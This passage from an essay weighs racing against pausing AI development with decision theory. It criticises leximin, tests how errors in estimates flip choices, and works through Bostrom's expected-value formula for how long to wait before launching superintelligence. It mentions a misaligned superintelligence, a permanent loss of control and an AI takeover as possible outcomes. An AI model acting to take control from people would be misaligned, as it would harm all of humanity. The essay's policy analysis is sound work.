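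Rawls also required that the chooser care little for gains above the minimum that maximin secures. When both options can end in extinction, that minimum is extinction, so the chooser would have to care little whether humanity gets anything better, and surely nobody takes that view. Setting extinction aside does not help much, because people at 10 or 11 would also care a great deal about getting something better. Sunstein notes that eliminating the worst cases for AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money and health. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that superintelligence might prevent some of these deaths.

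The remaining condition is that the rejected alternatives have outcomes one can hardly accept. This is equally true of racing and pausing, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose version of the precautionary principle Sunstein discusses, explains maximin with a choice between two options. The first gives you either 100 dollars or a bullet, and the second gives you either 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second if they knew nothing about the probabilities. If the second option could also end in a shooting, the reason for caution would be gone, and leximin would select the option with the 100 dollars.

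A chooser who cannot guarantee a tolerable minimum may still want the best chance of reaching one. If the minimum is 50, this favours racing under the first set of estimates, as the earlier count for X and Y showed. Under the second set it favours pausing, which reaches 50 in two states, while racing does so in one. Someone who cares intensely about a tolerable future therefore has reason to reject leximin's choice in both cases. But counting states can mislead, because one likely state may matter more than two unlikely ones.

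### Whether anyone knows more than the order

The ordinal defence might seem to suit AI better. The economist David Kelsey defended lexicographic rules such as maximin on the ground that decision-makers can rank outcomes without knowing how much worse one is than another. Sunstein cites Kelsey and replies that in many contexts they do know this roughly. He accepts that his own method fails when they don't, and suggests that it might be hard to compare the losses from a pandemic with the losses from spending huge sums to control it.

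A government might well be unable to say how much worse permanently losing control of AI would be than a major war. But it could easily say that the difference between the two is smaller than the difference between either one and a free and healthy world. The objection requires only this rough comparison.

The ordinal defence also assumes that the chooser knows the order of the outcomes, which is hard to know here. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, would kill everyone. After a loss of control, people might live comfortably or in misery. A war might kill a tenth of humanity or nine-tenths of it. A chooser who cannot tell which of these outcomes is worse cannot use the ordinal defence to justify a choice between racing and pausing.

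One reply is to describe each outcome in more detail, with mild and severe wars as separate states. But then the choice depends on how the analyst divides the possibilities, just as splitting one state reversed the choice between X and Y. If the extinction that follows a pause occurs in the state where racing would have gone best, an analyst might split that state by cause, separating extinction from a covert programme and extinction from the rapid advance after the pause. Leximin would then select racing. Splitting the state in which racing causes extinction, perhaps into an AI takeover and an engineered pandemic, would push leximin back towards pausing. Bostrom's 14 ways for a pause to fail don't all end in extinction, but an analyst who turned several of them into separate extinction states could easily make leximin favour racing.

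### How often a one-point lead would be wrong

Suppose now that everyone agrees on the list of states and on the scale, and that the only doubt concerns the estimates. The table applies the earlier formula to a true gap of 1 point, for three sizes of error. The last two columns show how often independent errors of the same size would put the averages in the wrong order, if everyone knows that both worst outcomes are 0:

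| Standard deviation of each estimate | Second-worst outcomes in the wrong order | Gap needed to cut that chance to 5% | Averages in the wrong order, first set | Averages in the wrong order, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 23 points | under 0.001% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 49% | 47 points | 1% | 10% |
| 30 | 49% | 70 points | 6% | 20% |

Nobody knows how large the errors are. A standard deviation of 20 on a 100-point scale does not seem excessive for the value of a world after a lost race or a failed pause, since people disagree about whether life in such a world would be worth living. The second-worst outcomes would then have to be almost half the scale apart before a chooser could be 95 per cent sure of their order. With a gap of 1 point, the estimates would put them in the right order only 51 per cent of the time. Some of the error would cancel if both estimates came from the same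 source, but probably not much, because a lost race and a failed pause do damage in such different ways.

The average is more robust but still unreliable. With a standard deviation of 30, it picks the wrong option in the second set one time in five. It also treats the four states as equally likely, which someone choosing under ignorance cannot justify, so the last two columns understate the uncertainty.

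Opponents of delay have made a similar complaint about small differences in probability. They argue that a 51 per cent chance that delay helps, against a 49 per cent chance that it hurts, is too fragile a reason to commit to a pause, because someone who always followed such margins would keep changing course as the analysis shifted. This is persuasive when changing course is disruptive, but the same reasoning counts against committing to a race on a margin of 51 to 49. The argument's strength also depends on the stakes. If delay could help or hurt by the same amount, someone who mistakenly follows a 2-point margin loses little in expectation. If racing could do far more harm than delay, the difference in expected harm is large even at 51 to 49.

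The complaint is stronger against leximin, because a small difference at one rank can decide a choice even when the options differ greatly at other ranks. A government that followed leximin and updated its estimates every year could switch repeatedly between racing and pausing, each time to gain a point or two, and bear the full burden of every change.

### Comparing the paths by expected value

Bostrom avoids this by comparing the paths by expected value. He counts the remaining years of life of people alive today, sets aside future generations, and assumes that these people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives safely, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy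 when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97 per cent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk over time. In the simplest version, the risk at launch starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r per year. The annual death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The best waiting time is

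t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative.

We can use Irving's 50 per cent as the starting risk, although his figure does not refer to an immediate launch. The best wait is about 9.4 years if research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, and 3.9 years if it halves the risk each year. If research cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, waiting gains too little, and launching at once is best under the formula.

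Under expected value, the best wait changes smoothly with the starting risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, raising the starting risk from 50 to 51 per cent lengthens the best wait by about ten weeks. Someone whose estimate of the starting risk is off by one percentage point therefore waits about ten weeks too long or too little, whereas under leximin a one-point change can switch the choice from racing to pausing. Expected value can still mislead if its inputs are badly wrong, and the rate at which safety research reduces risk is as uncertain as anything in the leximin example.

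The formula's results also depend on what it counts. In the example with a 9.4-year wait, launching is optimal under the formula when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19 per cent. Many people would find that appalling, and someone who values future generations has a reason to wait much longer. Bostrom leaves that question for later work and says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. He sums up a possible practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, when extra time for testing does the most good. A choice between only racing and pausing leaves out this combination.

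Bostrom also finds that giving priority to worse-off people usually favours moving faster. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain, and many of them cannot wait for better odds. The exception is the view that life beyond about 70 adds little, which gives more weight to the young and favours longer delays. Priority for the worst-off people and priority for the worst states of the world can therefore favour opposite policies. Anyone who supports a pause out of concern for the worst-off has to say which of the two they mean.

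### Other grounds for a pause

A cautious decision-maker who gives up leximin can still defend a pause, probably more convincingly, by appealing for example to the probability of extinction, which leximin ignores. Let p be the probability of extinction after racing and q the probability after pausing, and suppose that each option's other three outcomes are equally likely if people survive. In the first set of estimates, racing averages 56.7 and pausing 18.7 if people survive. If q is 10 per cent, pausing has the higher expected value only when p exceeds about 70 per cent. In the second set, the averages are 41 for racing and 61.7 for pausing. If p is 10 per cent, pausing has the higher expected value as long as q stays below about 40 per cent.

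The case for pausing becomes much stronger if extinction is far worse than every other outcome on the list. Suppose we keep the order of the outcomes in the first set but place every future in which people survive near the top of the scale. Racing becomes (0, 90, 96, 100) and pausing (0, 91, 92, 93). If racing has a 50 per cent chance of ending in extinction, pausing now has the higher expected value whenever its own chance is below about 48 per cent. A difference of 2 percentage points is enough because the expected values depend almost entirely on the chance of survival. Leximin also selects pausing here, but only because 91 exceeds 90, and it would do so even if pausing made extinction far more likely. The argument for pausing because extinction is so much worse than anything else relies on probabilities and on how much worse some outcomes are than others, and leximin uses neither.

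This argument requires at least a rough comparison of p and q, which a chooser under complete ignorance cannot make. But comparing two risks can be easier than measuring either. Someone who cannot say whether racing carries a 5 or a 50 per cent risk may still have good reason to think that more time for safety research would lower it. The question is then whether pausing adds more danger, through covert programmes and conflict, than it removes. Evidence about verification, or about how China responds to an offer, would help answer it.

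Another reason to pause is that a government can end a pause that turns out to be a mistake, but people cannot undo a permanent loss of control over AI. Sunstein notes that uncertainty can turn into measurable risk as people learn more, which may favour delay. He adds that delay has downsides that a regulator with little information cannot easily estimate. When Bostrom lets safety tests inform the decision, the best policy is to launch early if the tests keep going well and wait if they keep failing, rather than launch on a fixed date. Lifland's proposal is also conditional, since he would resume development if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

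A pause is reversible only if someone is able and willing to end it. Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that each new group of decision-makers would find its own reasons for delay. Deaths while people wait for better medicine are also irreversible, and so is a war that breaks out over cheating on the pause. Reversibility is therefore a stronger argument for a pause with inspections and an agreed way to end it than for an open-ended pause that nobody can verify.
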